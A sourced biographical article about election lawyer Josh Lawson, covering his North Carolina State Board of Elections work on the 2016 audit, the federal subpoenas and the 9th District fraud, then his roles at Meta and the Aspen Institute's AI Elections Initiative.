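# Josh Lawson: from North Carolina election law to Meta, the Aspen Institute and OpenAI

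## Who is Josh Lawson, and how did he come to election law?

Josh Lawson is an American lawyer who has worked on elections in state government, at technology companies and at a non-profit. From 2015 to 2019 he was general counsel, or chief lawyer, of the North Carolina State Board of Elections (the State Board), which supervises the state's elections. He later worked on election risk at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and directed work on AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute, a US non-profit. His latest documented post is at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Josh Lawson*, a profile from the Atlantic Council, gives his title there as head of civic and strategic risk. The Council, a Washington think tank, made him a 2025–2026 Millennium Fellow. He is not the Australian actor of the same name.

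The main sources for Lawson's life outside North Carolina are three short biographies, from the Atlantic Council, the Aspen Institute and Stanford Law School (*Josh Lawson*, a speaker's page for a 2025 conference). They agree on his posts and degrees, but this is weak confirmation, because all three contain nearly the same sentence about his enjoying "strategic work" for a democratic future and so probably go back to one text, most likely his own. They also give almost no dates. Press reports and the State Board's own announcements give much better dates for his years in North Carolina.

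| Date | Post or event | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Degrees from UCLA, George Washington University, the University of North Carolina and Duke; Coro fellowship | Unknown, though the first law degree must predate August 2015 (inferred) |
| Between January 2001 and January 2009 | Editor at the White House | Inferred |
| Unknown | Lawyer in private practice, aide to a former US attorney general | Unknown |
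| By early April 2014 | Spokesman for the State Board | Documented; starting date unknown |
| August 2015 | General counsel of the State Board | Documented |
| 13 May 2019 | Announces his resignation | Documented |
| 31 May 2019 | Last day at the State Board | Documented |
| By late March 2021 | Working in the private sector | Documented; employer not named |
| Between June 2019 and January 2024 | Head of electoral and emerging risk at Meta | Inferred |
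| By January 2024 | Directs the Aspen Institute's AI Elections Initiative | Documented; starting date unknown |
| By 2025 | Leads product policy work at OpenAI | Documented; starting date unknown |
| 2025–2026 | Head of civic and strategic risk at OpenAI | Documented; starting date unknown |

### Education and early work

Lawson studied politics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he earned a bachelor's degree, and at George Washington University, where he earned a master of professional studies. He also has a JD, the standard American qualification for practising law, from the University of North Carolina, and an LLM, an optional further law degree, from Duke University. He was a Coro fellow in public affairs, a full-time training role in which fellows rotate through placements in government, business and non-profit organisations.

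None of the biographies dates any of this. He must have had the JD by August 2015, because he was then the chief lawyer of a state agency, a job that requires a licence to practise. The Duke degree could have come before or after that.

Lawson was an editor at the White House, according to his Atlantic Council and Aspen Institute biographies, which don't name the president. The reporters Dukes and Fain wrote in *Secret until now, records reveal clash over the Trump DOJ's demand*, a March 2021 article about a federal investigation in North Carolina, that he had worked in the George W. Bush administration. This appears to be the same job, which would place it during Bush's two terms. What he edited is unknown.

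Lawson's time in private practice is the least clear part of his background. The Atlantic Council describes him as "aide to a former US attorney general in private practice", and the Aspen Institute as "an attorney in private practice". These are presumably the same job. No biography names the former attorney general, and the description would fit several people, because former attorneys general often join law firms.

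The order in which sources list Lawson's posts also leaves it unclear when he was in private practice. The Aspen biography goes backwards from Meta to North Carolina to the White House and lists private practice last, which would make it the earliest of the four. The Atlantic Council's list goes forwards from the White House to North Carolina and also ends with private practice, which would place it after 2019. Either is possible. Dukes and Fain described Lawson in 2021 as working in the private sector, which could mean a law firm or Meta.

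### From spokesman to general counsel

Lawson worked in the State Board's press office before moving to its legal office. The biographies mention only the later post, giving his title as chief state elections counsel.

The earliest dated record of Lawson at the State Board is from early April 2014, when *One to watch*, a post on the political blog Outside the Beltway, quoted him as its spokesman. The State Board had just told the legislature what it found when it compared its voter records with those of other states, 28 in all. The comparison found 765 people who had apparently voted in both North Carolina and another state in 2012, with the same name, date of birth and last four digits of a Social Security number. Another 35,750 matched on name and date of birth alone. Some conservative outlets reported this as proof of massive fraud.

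Lawson said that there were two possible explanations, a person voting twice or a clerical error at a polling station, and that an investigation would have to determine which was right. He also confirmed to another outlet that the looser list had a defect. North Carolina entered 1 January 1900 for voters whose date of birth it did not know, and at least one "match" was with an Arkansas voter who had the same name and the same placeholder date. Lawson was doing a spokesman's work, but he was already dealing with what a suspicious record proves, a question election lawyers face all the time.

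By September 2014 Lawson was a public information officer, answering questions about voter ID. A state law, House Bill 589, required voters to show photo ID from 2016, and the state had begun to offer free ID cards. The Durham Voice's *Time to worry about voter IDs?* reported that fewer than 500 people had applied for one, and that some community leaders were concerned the State Board was hardly advertising them. Lawson said the Board was waiting on purpose, because nobody needed ID for the November 2014 election and billboards might have made people think they did. The Board had hired about seven people for a campaign that would start after the vote. Voters who had no ID in November could sign a form saying so, and the Board would then write to them individually. His answer was reasonable, though two of the people the paper met at a Durham licence office had never heard of the rule or the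 free cards.

He was still spokesman in June 2015. Democracy North Carolina, a voting-rights group, had just estimated that new voting limits and polling-place problems kept at least 30,000 people from voting in 2014. Lawson told Public News Service that the State Board was carrying on with "business as usual" and would prepare to apply the new rules as written while it awaited the outcome of the trials over them.

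Two months later, in August 2015, Lawson became general counsel, the agency's chief lawyer. The post had been vacant since the winter. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Don Wright receives Order of the Long Leaf Pine award* (2015) announced on 29 January that Wright, general counsel since 2000, would retire on 2 February. The date of Lawson's appointment comes from the board's *Jackie Hyland to join State Board of Elections* (2015), which introduced Hyland, a television journalist, as the new public information officer from 9 December. It noted that Lawson, who previously held that job, "was promoted to general counsel in August".

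It is unclear who handled the legal work between February and August, or why Lawson was chosen. Wright had practised law in Goldsboro and spent 15 years in two other state departments before becoming the agency's lawyer, whereas Lawson's documented time at the State Board before his promotion was about 16 months, all of it as spokesman. He may well have been the first person to hold that job, because when his successor, Hyland, left, an announcement on BladenOnline described the next appointee as the agency's third public information officer.

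### What the State Board is

"State Board" refers both to a small panel of political appointees and to the professional staff who work under it. Lawson was always on the staff, so he had no vote on the panel's decisions.

The North Carolina State Board of Elections has "overall responsibility" for running elections and for the disclosure of campaign finance, according to an archived page from the agency. The 100 county boards do the daily work of an election. The State Board supervises them and certifies results, which officially makes the results final.

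During Lawson's early years at the North Carolina State Board of Elections, the governor appointed its five members. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for Governor Josh Stein in a later lawsuit over the same powers, sets out the rules: no more than three members could belong to one party, and the governor chose from lists supplied by the chairs of the two largest parties. In practice, the governor's party got the third seat and with it the majority. When a Republican member resigned in July 2015, the Republican governor, Pat McCrory, replaced him with James Baker, whom the board's *Baker joins State Board of Elections* (2015) called "the third Republican member of the bipartisan State Board". Lawson was promoted while that seat was empty.

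The members appoint an executive director, who runs the staff. Kim Westbrook Strach was the director throughout Lawson's documented time there, having taken the post in 2013 under a panel that McCrory had appointed. Staff do not have to leave when the majority changes hands, but a new majority can replace the director, and senior staff may then leave too. A new majority again replaced the director in 2025, after the legislature moved the agency into the state auditor's office and gave the panel a Republican majority. The North Carolina State Board of Elections (2025) announced that five new members had taken their oaths on 7 May and immediately chosen a new executive director. WFAE (2025), a Charlotte public radio station, reported that the agency also had a new general counsel by November.

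The State Board also investigates voting and campaign finance. It had its own investigations team by June 2014, when an entry in the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Press Releases* announced a new investigator. Before Lawson's time as counsel, Strach had overseen campaign finance inquiries into a Democratic speaker of the state House and a former Democratic governor, according to the Associated Press (2019).

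The State Board cannot bring criminal charges. District attorneys, the local prosecutors, do that in North Carolina's courts, and US attorneys do it in federal courts. The board can only refer a suspected crime, which means giving its evidence to a prosecutor, who then decides whether to charge anyone. After an audit of the 2016 election, for example, it sent many of the suspect cases to district attorneys, as Dukes and Fain reported. The board's own strongest remedy is to throw out an election result and order a new vote, as it did in a congressional race in 2019.

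### The fight over who appoints the members

The five-member panel stayed in place through Lawson's first 16 months as general counsel. In November 2016 Roy Cooper, a Democrat, defeated McCrory, and under the existing rules Cooper could have appointed a Democratic majority. The Republican-controlled legislature set out to change the rules before that could happen. In the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Stein's lawyers count four attempts between 2016 and 2018.

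McCrory signed the first law in December 2016, shortly before leaving office. It would have created an eight-member panel, half of it appointed by the legislature, but a three-judge court struck it down. The second law let the governor appoint all eight members but required him to choose four from each party's list, so neither party could have a majority. The state Supreme Court struck that down too. During the litigation, from June 2017 to March 2018, the State Board had a director, a general counsel and a staff, but no members.

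A third law, in 2018, produced a panel of nine. Cooper appointed four Democrats and four Republicans, and then a ninth member from outside both parties, whom he chose from two people the other eight had nominated. The eight had first deadlocked several times over whom to put forward, the Associated Press reported. A court rejected this version as well, in October 2018, and the following month voters turned down a constitutional amendment for yet another eight-member panel, by 62 per cent to 38. (The governor's brief describes the panel as having had five members continuously from 1901 to 2024. As a statement of the lawful structure that may be defensible. As a description of who sat there in 2018 it is wrong.)

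The nine-member panel ended in December 2018, and the board had no members until 31 January 2019, when a new law restored the five-member board and Cooper finally got a Democratic majority. In less than four years as general counsel, Lawson had worked for a board with a Republican majority, an evenly balanced one and one with a Democratic majority, with two periods in between when it had no members.

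The last of these panels replaced Strach on 13 May 2019. Lawson announced his resignation after the vote, WFAE (2019) reported that day. The Associated Press reported at the time that Friday 31 May would be the last day for both, and the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2019) had announced the same date for Strach, but Dukes and Fain later wrote that both left in June. Lawson's deputy, Katelyn Love, took over as general counsel.

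## What did he do as North Carolina's chief elections lawyer?

Four episodes from Lawson's time as general counsel left a substantial public record: an audit of the 2016 election, a fight over federal subpoenas, the investigation that overturned a congressional election, and the vote that led to his resignation. He was seldom the central figure, so separating his part from those of Strach and the panel's members takes some care.

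### The audit of the 2016 election

In April 2017 the North Carolina State Board of Elections published an audit of the November 2016 election, in which nearly 4.8 million people had voted. It found 508 ineligible votes, or about one in every 9,400 cast: 441 by suspected felons still serving sentences, including probation or parole, 41 by non-citizens, 24 cases of double voting, and 2 cases of people voting in the name of a relative who had just died. The ineligible votes would not have changed the outcome of any contest, even if all of them had gone to the winner.

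Staff found these cases by comparing the voter file with other government databases and then investigating the matches. For felons, they compared dates of birth and driver's licence numbers with a state list of people serving felony sentences, checked whether each match had voted, and looked the person up in a second criminal-records database. Finally, they sent letters and conducted interviews. In the process, they cleared more than 100 of the people first flagged. But the 441 cases were still open. Investigators had sent only 16 to district attorneys and expected to send the other 425 later. The figure of 508 therefore combines some well-supported cases with a much larger number still under investigation.

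Non-citizens were harder to identify because the data were worse. Staff looked for voters whose driver's licence records carried a code for non-citizens, then checked them in SAVE, the US Department of Homeland Security's database of immigration status. SAVE showed that 97.6 per cent of these voters were citizens. But SAVE was also unreliable. About three-quarters of the people who later proved their citizenship still appeared in it as non-citizens. The agency therefore removed nobody from the rolls because of the databases alone, and wrote to the people flagged in both.

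Of these 136 people, 41 admitted that they were not citizens, 34 sent documents proving that they were, and 61 did not reply. The total of 508 includes only the 41, though Dukes and Fain later mistakenly described the roughly 500 votes as including all 136. Depending on how many of the 61 were citizens, the true number of non-citizens in this group could be anywhere from 41 to 102. We should be cautious about assuming that all 61 were non-citizens, since 34 of the 75 people who replied, or 45 per cent, were citizens.

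The same audits also led county boards to count 428 eligible voters' provisional ballots that they would otherwise have left out, almost as many as the suspected felon votes.

Lawson's role in this is unknown, and the audit does not mention his name. As general counsel, he presumably reviewed the audit, which raised possible crimes by several hundred people. Its main warning was that a database match does not prove an illegal vote, a point he had also made as spokesman in 2014.

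### The federal subpoenas

The audit soon attracted the attention of federal prosecutors. In a later letter to them, the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2021) wrote that the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of North Carolina had issued a subpoena on 5 May 2017. The agency's lawyers confirmed by telephone that the subpoena covered only the 136 suspected non-citizen voters, and the agency delivered the records on 22 May. It then heard nothing more about the matter for over a year.

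On 31 August 2018, the Friday before Labor Day, the same office faxed new subpoenas to the State Board and 44 county boards on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. The subpoenas covered eight years of registration applications and other forms from the state, and five years of poll books, voting records and completed ballots from the counties. Bought (2018) reported in *'Fishing expedition' could compromise privacy of millions of NC voters* that officials could trace 2,268,167 of those ballots to the people who cast them, because each early ballot carried a number assigned to the voter. The request to the State Board alone covered more than 15 million documents. The deadline was 25 September, while officials were preparing for the November election. The State Board's chairman, Andy Penry, recalled in WRAL's *State elections board to challenge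 federal voter records subpoenas* that some county officials had thought the faxes were fake and wondered about a Russian plot.

Lawson handled the first response to the subpoenas. He called those sent to the counties "the most exhaustive on record". In an email, he told Sebastian Kielmanovich, the assistant US attorney who had issued them, that complying would keep county staff from urgent work before absentee and early voting. He also said that he was not the counties' lawyer and could not ask for extensions on their behalf. Kielmanovich replied that he would consider extensions for counties that promised to preserve the records, but expected the others to meet the deadline.

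The prosecutors softened their demands less than a week after the subpoenas arrived, before any court challenge. In a letter to Lawson on 6 September, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) answered the objections he had raised in calls and emails. It offered to wait until January 2019 if the State Board would preserve the records, to accept them in instalments, and to discuss a narrower demand, which might leave out some of the ballots. It also asked the boards to black out the votes, as far as possible, on any ballots they did hand over. These terms would protect the November election and most of the secrecy of the ballot. They are probably the clearest evidence of Lawson's own effect on events in these years, though public criticism was also growing, so he may not deserve all the credit.

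The panel voted unanimously, across party lines, on 7 September to have the state attorney general, Josh Stein, try to quash the subpoenas anyway. Penry pointed out that prosecutors had not withdrawn them, and that state law made it a crime to give anyone voted ballots without a court order.

Stein's office took the matter to court in January 2019, and the two sides then agreed on a far shorter list. Strach (2019), in *Numbered Memo 2019-01*, told county officials that prosecutors now needed records on 289 people previously registered in the eastern counties, and that the State Board was also supplying records on about 500 people elsewhere, for a total of nearly 800. Later accounts put the number at about 700, made up of the 136 suspected voters and some 564 other registrants whom prosecutors had known about since February 2017, but none explains the difference. Because of the agreement,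 the judge denied the motion to quash without deciding whether the original subpoenas were lawful.

The investigation ended in March 2021 with charges against about 70 people, more than 40 of them for illegal voting. Most of the 23 people in the 2018 cases pleaded guilty, and some paid fines as low as $25, though four faced jail. In 2019, prosecutors told the judge they had uncovered "potentially more systemic voter fraud" than the State Board had indicated. When the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) announced some of the last cases, it said there were no conspiracy charges.

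#### Did the State Board obstruct the investigation?

In a sealed filing in February 2019, prosecutors told the judge that the State Board had "impeded this investigation at nearly every turn". They accused it of withholding documents and failing to answer calls. They also said it had revealed an investigation they wanted to keep secret by writing to all 136 suspected non-citizens despite the Justice Department's reservations. In 2021 they added that the board's delays had let the time limit for prosecution run out in nine cases.

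The State Board's answer about the documents is strong. It said it took 17 days to deliver everything the first subpoena covered, and that prosecutors waited until August 2018 to ask for records on the other 564 people. It also said it had sent ICE a draft data-sharing agreement and received no reply. A spokesman for the prosecutors said they stood by their filings.

The agency's answer about the letters to voters is weaker. Katelyn Love, Lawson's deputy, told the court that in a May 2017 call, prosecutors had encouraged the agency to keep contacting voters directly. But the audit published in April gave the results of those letters, so the first ones must have gone out before the call. The better defence is that such letters were routine, since the agency's agreement to use federal immigration data involved giving people a chance to correct their records.

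In January 2019, two Republican legislators criticized the State Board in a letter urging it to comply with the subpoenas. PolitiFact found the letter misleading or lacking context in several places. After the charges in 2021, Carolina Journal quoted Andy Jackson of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative North Carolina think tank, as seeing "a failure of oversight" by the State Board, although he saw no sign of a systematic effort to register non-citizens. He had a point about oversight, because prosecutors had found 12 people who got onto the rolls after ticking "no" to the citizenship question and 8 who had left it blank. The State Board supervises the county boards that process those forms.

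The State Board's 2021 letter refers only to its "counsel", so it is unclear how much of the disputed contact with prosecutors Lawson handled himself. He declined to comment when Dukes and Fain asked him about the case that year.

### The 9th Congressional District

During the same period federal prosecutors also had evidence from the State Board of a more serious kind of fraud. In December 2016 the board had voted unanimously to send them an investigation of absentee ballots in Bladen County, in the state's rural south-east. In January 2017 Strach sent a letter warning that the people responsible would probably do it again. Within a month, according to Lawson in the Los Angeles Times' *North Carolina asked Trump administration to open vote fraud case last year*, state investigators held the first of several meetings at which they gave the FBI and prosecutors evidence against Leslie McCrae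 Dowless, a local political operative, and others. The federal prosecutors brought no charges. The State Board referred the case to state prosecutors in January 2018, but they had not brought charges by that November's election either.

Dowless was by then working for Mark Harris, the Republican candidate for Congress in the 9th District. Harris finished 905 votes ahead of the Democrat, Dan McCready, a lead of about 0.3 per cent. In the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Investigation of Election Irregularities Affecting Counties Within the 9th Congressional District*, the order it issued in March 2019, the panel set out how Dowless's operation had worked:

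- Dowless paid workers in cash to collect forms requesting absentee ballots, at first $150 for every 50 forms. He kept copies, which gave him voters' signatures and Social Security numbers.
- Once the ballots had arrived, workers returned to the voters' homes and collected them, which is illegal in North Carolina. Some ballots were blank and unsealed, and workers filled them in.
- Workers signed as witnesses to votes they had not seen. They matched the colour of the voter's ink and posted the ballots in small batches to avoid attention.

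On 27 November 2018, the panel declined to certify the result after investigators and agency lawyers briefed it in private. The staff kept investigating during the weeks when the panel had no members. Harris sued to have his victory certified, but a judge refused. The staff interviewed 142 voters and obtained more than 100,000 pages of records by subpoena.

#### The hearing

The new panel held a public hearing from 18 to 21 February 2019. Strach led the questioning, which Carolina Journal called unusual because she is not a lawyer. Lawson also questioned witnesses, including Andy Yates, the consultant who had paid Dowless on the campaign's behalf. Burns reported in *Filled with bombshell revelations, 9th District hearing ends with new election* that Lawson suggested to Yates that Dowless had claimed payment for more request forms than he had collected. The next day a State Board lawyer, whom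 Burns did not name, said the agreed price was $4 a form but the 2017 payments worked out at about $51 a form.

Lawson was most prominent on the last morning of the hearing, when he raised the Harris campaign's failure to produce documents. Subpoenas in December and February had required all its records about Dowless and absentee voting since January 2016. The agency's lawyers had disputed the campaign's refusal to hand over anything from before July 2017. On 17 February, the day before the hearing began, they asked for written confirmation that they now had everything since March 2017. The campaign's lawyer, John Branch, confirmed that it had produced all the relevant documents it had found, apart from privileged ones.

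It had not produced emails in which Harris's son John warned his father that Dowless was probably collecting ballots illegally. John Harris, himself a federal prosecutor, had already given them to investigators. The campaign offered its own copies only when he was about to testify on 20 February. Late that evening it handed over more than 800 further pages, including a message in which Mark Harris asked a judge to put him in touch with "the guy whose absentee ballot project" had helped a rival in 2016. (Talking Points Memo (2019) placed this message among the documents offered before the son testified. The panel's order and Roll Call's *Previously unseen messages from Harris roil North Carolina House race hearing* (2019) both date it to that night.)

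Lawson told the panel that the campaign had offered documents 15 minutes before John Harris took the stand, although the State Board had known about them for weeks. "I'm here to own that," Branch replied. He said he had mistakenly believed that the subpoena did not cover them. McCready's lawyer asked the panel to assume that the missing documents would have hurt the campaign (an "adverse inference"), but the chairman, Robert Cordle, refused. In its written order, however, the panel found Branch's explanation unpersuasive and counted the missing documents among its reasons for doubting the election.

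Mark Harris testified later that morning and called for a new election himself that afternoon. The panel then unanimously ordered one. The late documents added to the pressure on him, but his son's testimony had probably hurt his case more.

State law allowed the panel to order a new election, even without proof that fraud had changed the winner, if irregularities "taint the results of the entire election and cast doubt on its fairness". This mattered because it was unclear whether fraud had changed the winner. Harris received 679 postal votes in Bladen and Robeson, the two counties where Dowless's workers were most active, so he would still have led by 226 without any of them. But 2,088 absentee ballots sent to voters in those counties never came back. About 26 per cent of the people who had requested one in Bladen, and 36 per cent in Robeson, did not vote, compared with 10 per cent in the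 rest of the district. Nobody could tell how many of these people Dowless's workers had kept from voting.

Lawson signed the certificate confirming that the agency had sent the order to the candidates. He may also have drafted the order, as agency lawyers often do, but its author is unknown.

State prosecutors announced indictments within a week of the hearing. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Statement on indictments in election fraud probe* (2019) noted that the charges concerned both the 2018 primary and the 2016 election, whose irregularities the board had reported to prosecutors two years earlier. Harris did not run again, and another Republican, Dan Bishop, won the new election in September 2019, according to WCCB Charlotte's *North Carolina Prosecutor Ends Probe Of Ex-Congressional Candidate*. The district attorney decided in 2020 not to charge Harris.

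### Strach's removal and Lawson's resignation

The hearing won Strach national attention, but she lost her job less than three months later. On 13 May 2019, the day before the primary for the new 9th District election, the panel's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to replace her with Karen Brinson Bell, a former county elections director. Lawson resigned within an hour, according to Ken Raymond, one of the Republicans.

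In his resignation letter, quoted in WFAE's *In Partisan Vote, Elections Board Replaces Kim Strach As Executive Director*, Lawson wrote that the agency served voters best when it chose "accountability over complacency, people over partisanship, and the future over our past". He also warned board members of growing threats to election security and public trust. He did not mention Strach or accuse anyone directly in this passage, but given the timing, "people over partisanship" was very likely a criticism of the vote.

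Cordle denied that the decision was political. He praised Strach as an investigator, but said that some county boards felt the State Board treated them unfairly and that the agency needed to communicate better with them before a complicated 2020 election. Raymond found these reasons so weak that he attributed the decision to "extreme Democrat partisanship". The other Republican, David Black, blamed outside political pressure and said that Strach had been fair in her investigations, including the one into Harris. The state Democratic Party's director called Strach McCrory's "hand-picked" choice and noted that her husband, a lawyer, had represented Republican legislative leaders in redistricting cases.

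The vote split exactly by party, and the simplest explanation is that a new majority wanted its own director. Cordle's complaint about the counties may have been sincere, but it does not explain the split. The vote did not cover Lawson's job, and he chose to leave with Strach on 31 May.

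## What did he do at Meta and then at the Aspen Institute?

### Meta

Lawson's title at Meta was Head of Electoral and Emerging Risk. His Aspen Institute biography describes him as an executive who "led policy and product work", and little else about the job is public. At a social media company, policy work usually means writing the rules for posts and advertisements, and product work means building features and enforcement tools. That could cover nearly everything Meta did about elections, so the phrase does not show which decisions were his.

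Lawson left the State Board on 31 May 2019. In 2024 he moderated a panel, Aspen Digital's *Data, Democracy, and Decisions*, where he recalled being at Meta in the lead-up to 2020. He had probably left Meta by 28 June 2023, when the podcast Tying It Together with Tim Boyum (2023) introduced him as "recent" head of electoral and emerging risk. He therefore spent at most about four years there. The private-sector job that Dukes and Fain mentioned in March 2021 was very likely at Meta.

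There is no public record of Lawson testifying or giving press interviews for Meta. On the 2024 panel he said only that public expectations had changed since his time at Meta. Before the 2020 election people asked what the companies would do about false information, but by 2024 they were asking how the companies would detect and label AI content, which he considered a fundamentally different question.

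Facebook had at least two disputes with election officials in this period. In October 2019 it began offering states customised dashboards on CrowdTangle, a tool it owned for tracking how posts spread, and asked officials to report false posts about voting. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, obtained emails about the offer, and its *Facebook Leans on States to Spot Voter Interference* (2020) showed that the dashboards left out private groups and most individual users. A Vermont official asked Facebook to add public posts by ordinary people, and the company refused on privacy grounds. That left officials looking for false claims without seeing many of the places where they spread. But letting government officials search what private citizens wrote about elections would have raised its own problems.

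The other dispute was about advertising. Facebook had counted election offices' advertisements as political since 2018, and it banned new political advertisements in the last week of the 2020 and 2022 campaigns, so an office could not buy a new one that week to correct a false rumour or announce a late change. Votebeat's *Facebook’s political ad ban sweeps up election officials* (2022) reported objections from both national associations of state election officials. Connecticut had faced a late change shortly before its 2020 primary, when a storm cut power to more than a million households and the state used social media to tell voters about new absentee rules.

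Meta (2022) pointed out that officials could still use Voting Alerts, notices that appeared in users' feeds, and that users had already received more than 80 million election notifications that year. Election offices could therefore still reach voters, but the ban took away a tool they wanted, and Meta never properly explained why. The company had already exempted news organisations from a rule on labelling political speech, so it could make exceptions.

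Neither account of these disputes mentions Lawson, and the first dispute may have begun before he joined the company. As a former state election lawyer, he would have understood the officials' complaints, but it is not known whether he took their side inside the company.

### The AI Elections Initiative

By January 2024 Lawson was director of AI and democracy at Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology and information programme, under its executive director, Vivian Schiller. On 5 January the programme announced the AI Elections Initiative, which Lawson led. In a blog post three days later, *Aspen Launches New Initiative on AI and Elections*, the election-law scholar Rick Hasen (2024) called him "the great Josh Lawson", which suggests that he was already well regarded by election lawyers.

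The initiative started from the idea that the people who could protect an election were not talking to each other enough. Aspen Digital's *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024) based this on interviews with more than 60 experts and listed nine concerns, including smaller safety teams at social media platforms, harassment of election officials and AI-written malware. Aspen Digital planned to bring officials, companies, journalists and civil society groups together and publish practical advice up to and beyond the presidential inauguration in January 2025.

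Aspen Digital named eight funders, including the MacArthur, Packard, Skoll and McGovern foundations and Stand Together, a philanthropic group. An advisory council guided the work. Its co-chairs were Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser; Klon Kitchen, a national security analyst; and Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington state. Aspen Digital listed 33 other members, including staff from Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, along with civil rights leaders, academics and the former head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

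The council's membership was broad, but nobody on the list was there as a serving election official, although the initiative existed largely to help such officials. Nobody represented Meta or X, two of the platforms where false claims about voting were most likely to spread. Four of the eight funders were also on the council, either in person or through a senior employee, so it was not independent of its funders. This is common among non-profits, and there is no sign that it changed the council's advice.

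About 100 researchers, funders and civil society representatives attended the initiative's January meeting in Miami, and around 250 people attended its February session for the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states. Tom Latkowski, a junior colleague of Lawson's, edited a monthly newsletter of articles on AI and elections. Its first issue, *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter* (Latkowski, 2024), also announced a March conference at Columbia University, with Hillary Clinton among the speakers, and an invitation-only day in April with the investor Reid Hoffman, for technology companies, investors and election officials. Aspen Digital's 28 October webinar, *5 Post-Election Moments to Watch For* (2024), covered what could go wrong between election day and the inauguration.

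Lawson moderated the panel of 1 May 2024. He asked the panellists how earlier technologies had affected elections, how companies decide which problems to work on, how the risks might differ between communities, and how to keep up pressure for AI governance after the vote. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described a test in which election officials checked chatbots' answers to ordinary questions about voting. She recalled that about 70 per cent of the answers were inaccurate, usually in one detail that only a local official would notice.

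### What the guidance asked of an election office

In June 2024 the council published three checklists, one on false information aimed at particular places ("hyperlocal voter suppression"), one on propaganda in many languages, and one on deepfakes of public figures. Lawson ran the programme that produced them, but his part in writing them is unknown.

Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024) is the closest of the three to his old job. One of its examples is a text message telling voters that there is a six-hour wait at "Peace Elementary", a polling place. A county election office following the advice would prepare for such a message and respond to it roughly as follows:

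1. Months ahead, it moves its website to a .gov address, which only government bodies can get, and applies for verification badges on its social media accounts. Voters can then tell its messages from imitations.
2. It publicises ID rules, opening hours and polling places early, and encourages early voting. People who have already voted cannot be put off by a false story about queues.
3. It recruits people whom voters already trust, such as clergy, business owners, veterans and leaders of language minorities, to pass on official information and send questions back to the office.
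4. It writes a plan for alerting local newsrooms and community leaders, and makes sure staff can update the website quickly.
5. During voting, staff watch social media for false claims. When they learn of the text, they publish the correct information, put the plan into action and tell the platforms. Any text they send to voters includes a .gov link.

Much of this is ordinary good practice and would work equally well against a rumour that didn't involve AI. That is a strength, because the office can answer a message without first working out how someone made it. The .gov advice also addressed a weakness. Bogen told the May panel that, as she remembered it, fewer than half of the election websites her organisation had checked used a .gov address. The fifth step is the weakest, because staff who watch social media will not see a private text message. They depend on a voter reporting it, perhaps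 after others have already gone home.

Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024) warned that a caller could imitate the state elections director's voice and tell a county administrator to change a procedure, so election offices should agree in advance on how to confirm such instructions. The council also advised against teaching voters to spot deepfakes, because AI was improving too fast for individual skill to keep up and the effort could make people suspicious of everything. It recommended translating official material into other languages, with AI if necessary, but checking the results and telling readers when a machine had translated them, according to Nextgov's *Use AI to fight AI-generated election threats, report recommends* (2024).

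### Lawson's own views

Lawson gave his own opinions mainly in interviews in early 2024. The fullest is Aspen Digital's *Preparing for the AI Election Impact*, an interview with him and two colleagues that Peabody (2024) published on 1 February.

He worried most about messages meant to discourage voting in a particular place, and about propaganda translated into languages that few bad actors could write in before. On the May panel he imagined a WhatsApp campaign urging Arabic speakers in Dearborn, Michigan, to boycott the election. He also expected fake news sites and floods of AI content during a crisis, such as a disputed result.

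Lawson thought deepfakes of presidential candidates were less dangerous than many people feared, because national reporters and rival campaigns would expose them. He worried more about local races. "It's about your local mayor's race", he said in WYSU's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024), an NPR report, pointing out that many places no longer had local journalists to check a fake. In national races he was more concerned about the "liar's dividend", which lets politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake once people know that fakes exist.

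In his boldest prediction, Lawson told NPR that AI would probably be able to hold live spoken conversations before the November election, and that someone could use it to call voters one by one, in several languages, with false information about their polling places. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that studies deepfakes, was sceptical of this kind of scenario on Lawson's panel in May, saying that mass personalised, interactive AI was not happening and that talk of it was close to fearmongering. He had seen cruder personalisation in India, where candidates had sent more than 50 million messages in which an avatar addressed the voter by name.

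Lawson doubted that legal bans would be enough. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices. *It seems like something from the far-off future* (Swenson, 2024) quoted his response that the worst offenders "know what they're doing is unlawful". He thought laws were a good start but that social habits also had to change, until people treated deepfakes like spam: "They're annoying, they happen, but they don't ruin our day."

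He asked election officials to keep building information sources that voters would turn to first, and journalists to cover AI without giving a platform to people who misuse it. He wanted social media companies and civil society to promote trusted local voices, since he did not expect reliable detection tools before the election. He said much less about what AI developers should do. The council's checklists contain the specific demands on them, such as refusing to alter images of public figures.

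### How his predictions held up

Lawson was right about presidential deepfakes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concluded that the expected flood of AI falsehoods never came, and that the year's viral lies relied mostly on old techniques such as text posts. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* found little apparent effect from faked celebrity endorsements and faked videos of candidates. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) also reported no significant impact on its services, though Meta has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

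The best-known American case fits his argument well. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters, mostly Democrats, received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. People recognised the fake almost at once, and two weeks after the primary the state attorney general named the Texas company behind it. The call does not seem to have made much difference to the vote. It was an attempt at voter suppression by telephone, as Lawson feared, but it imitated one of the country's most famous politicians and gave every voter the same message.

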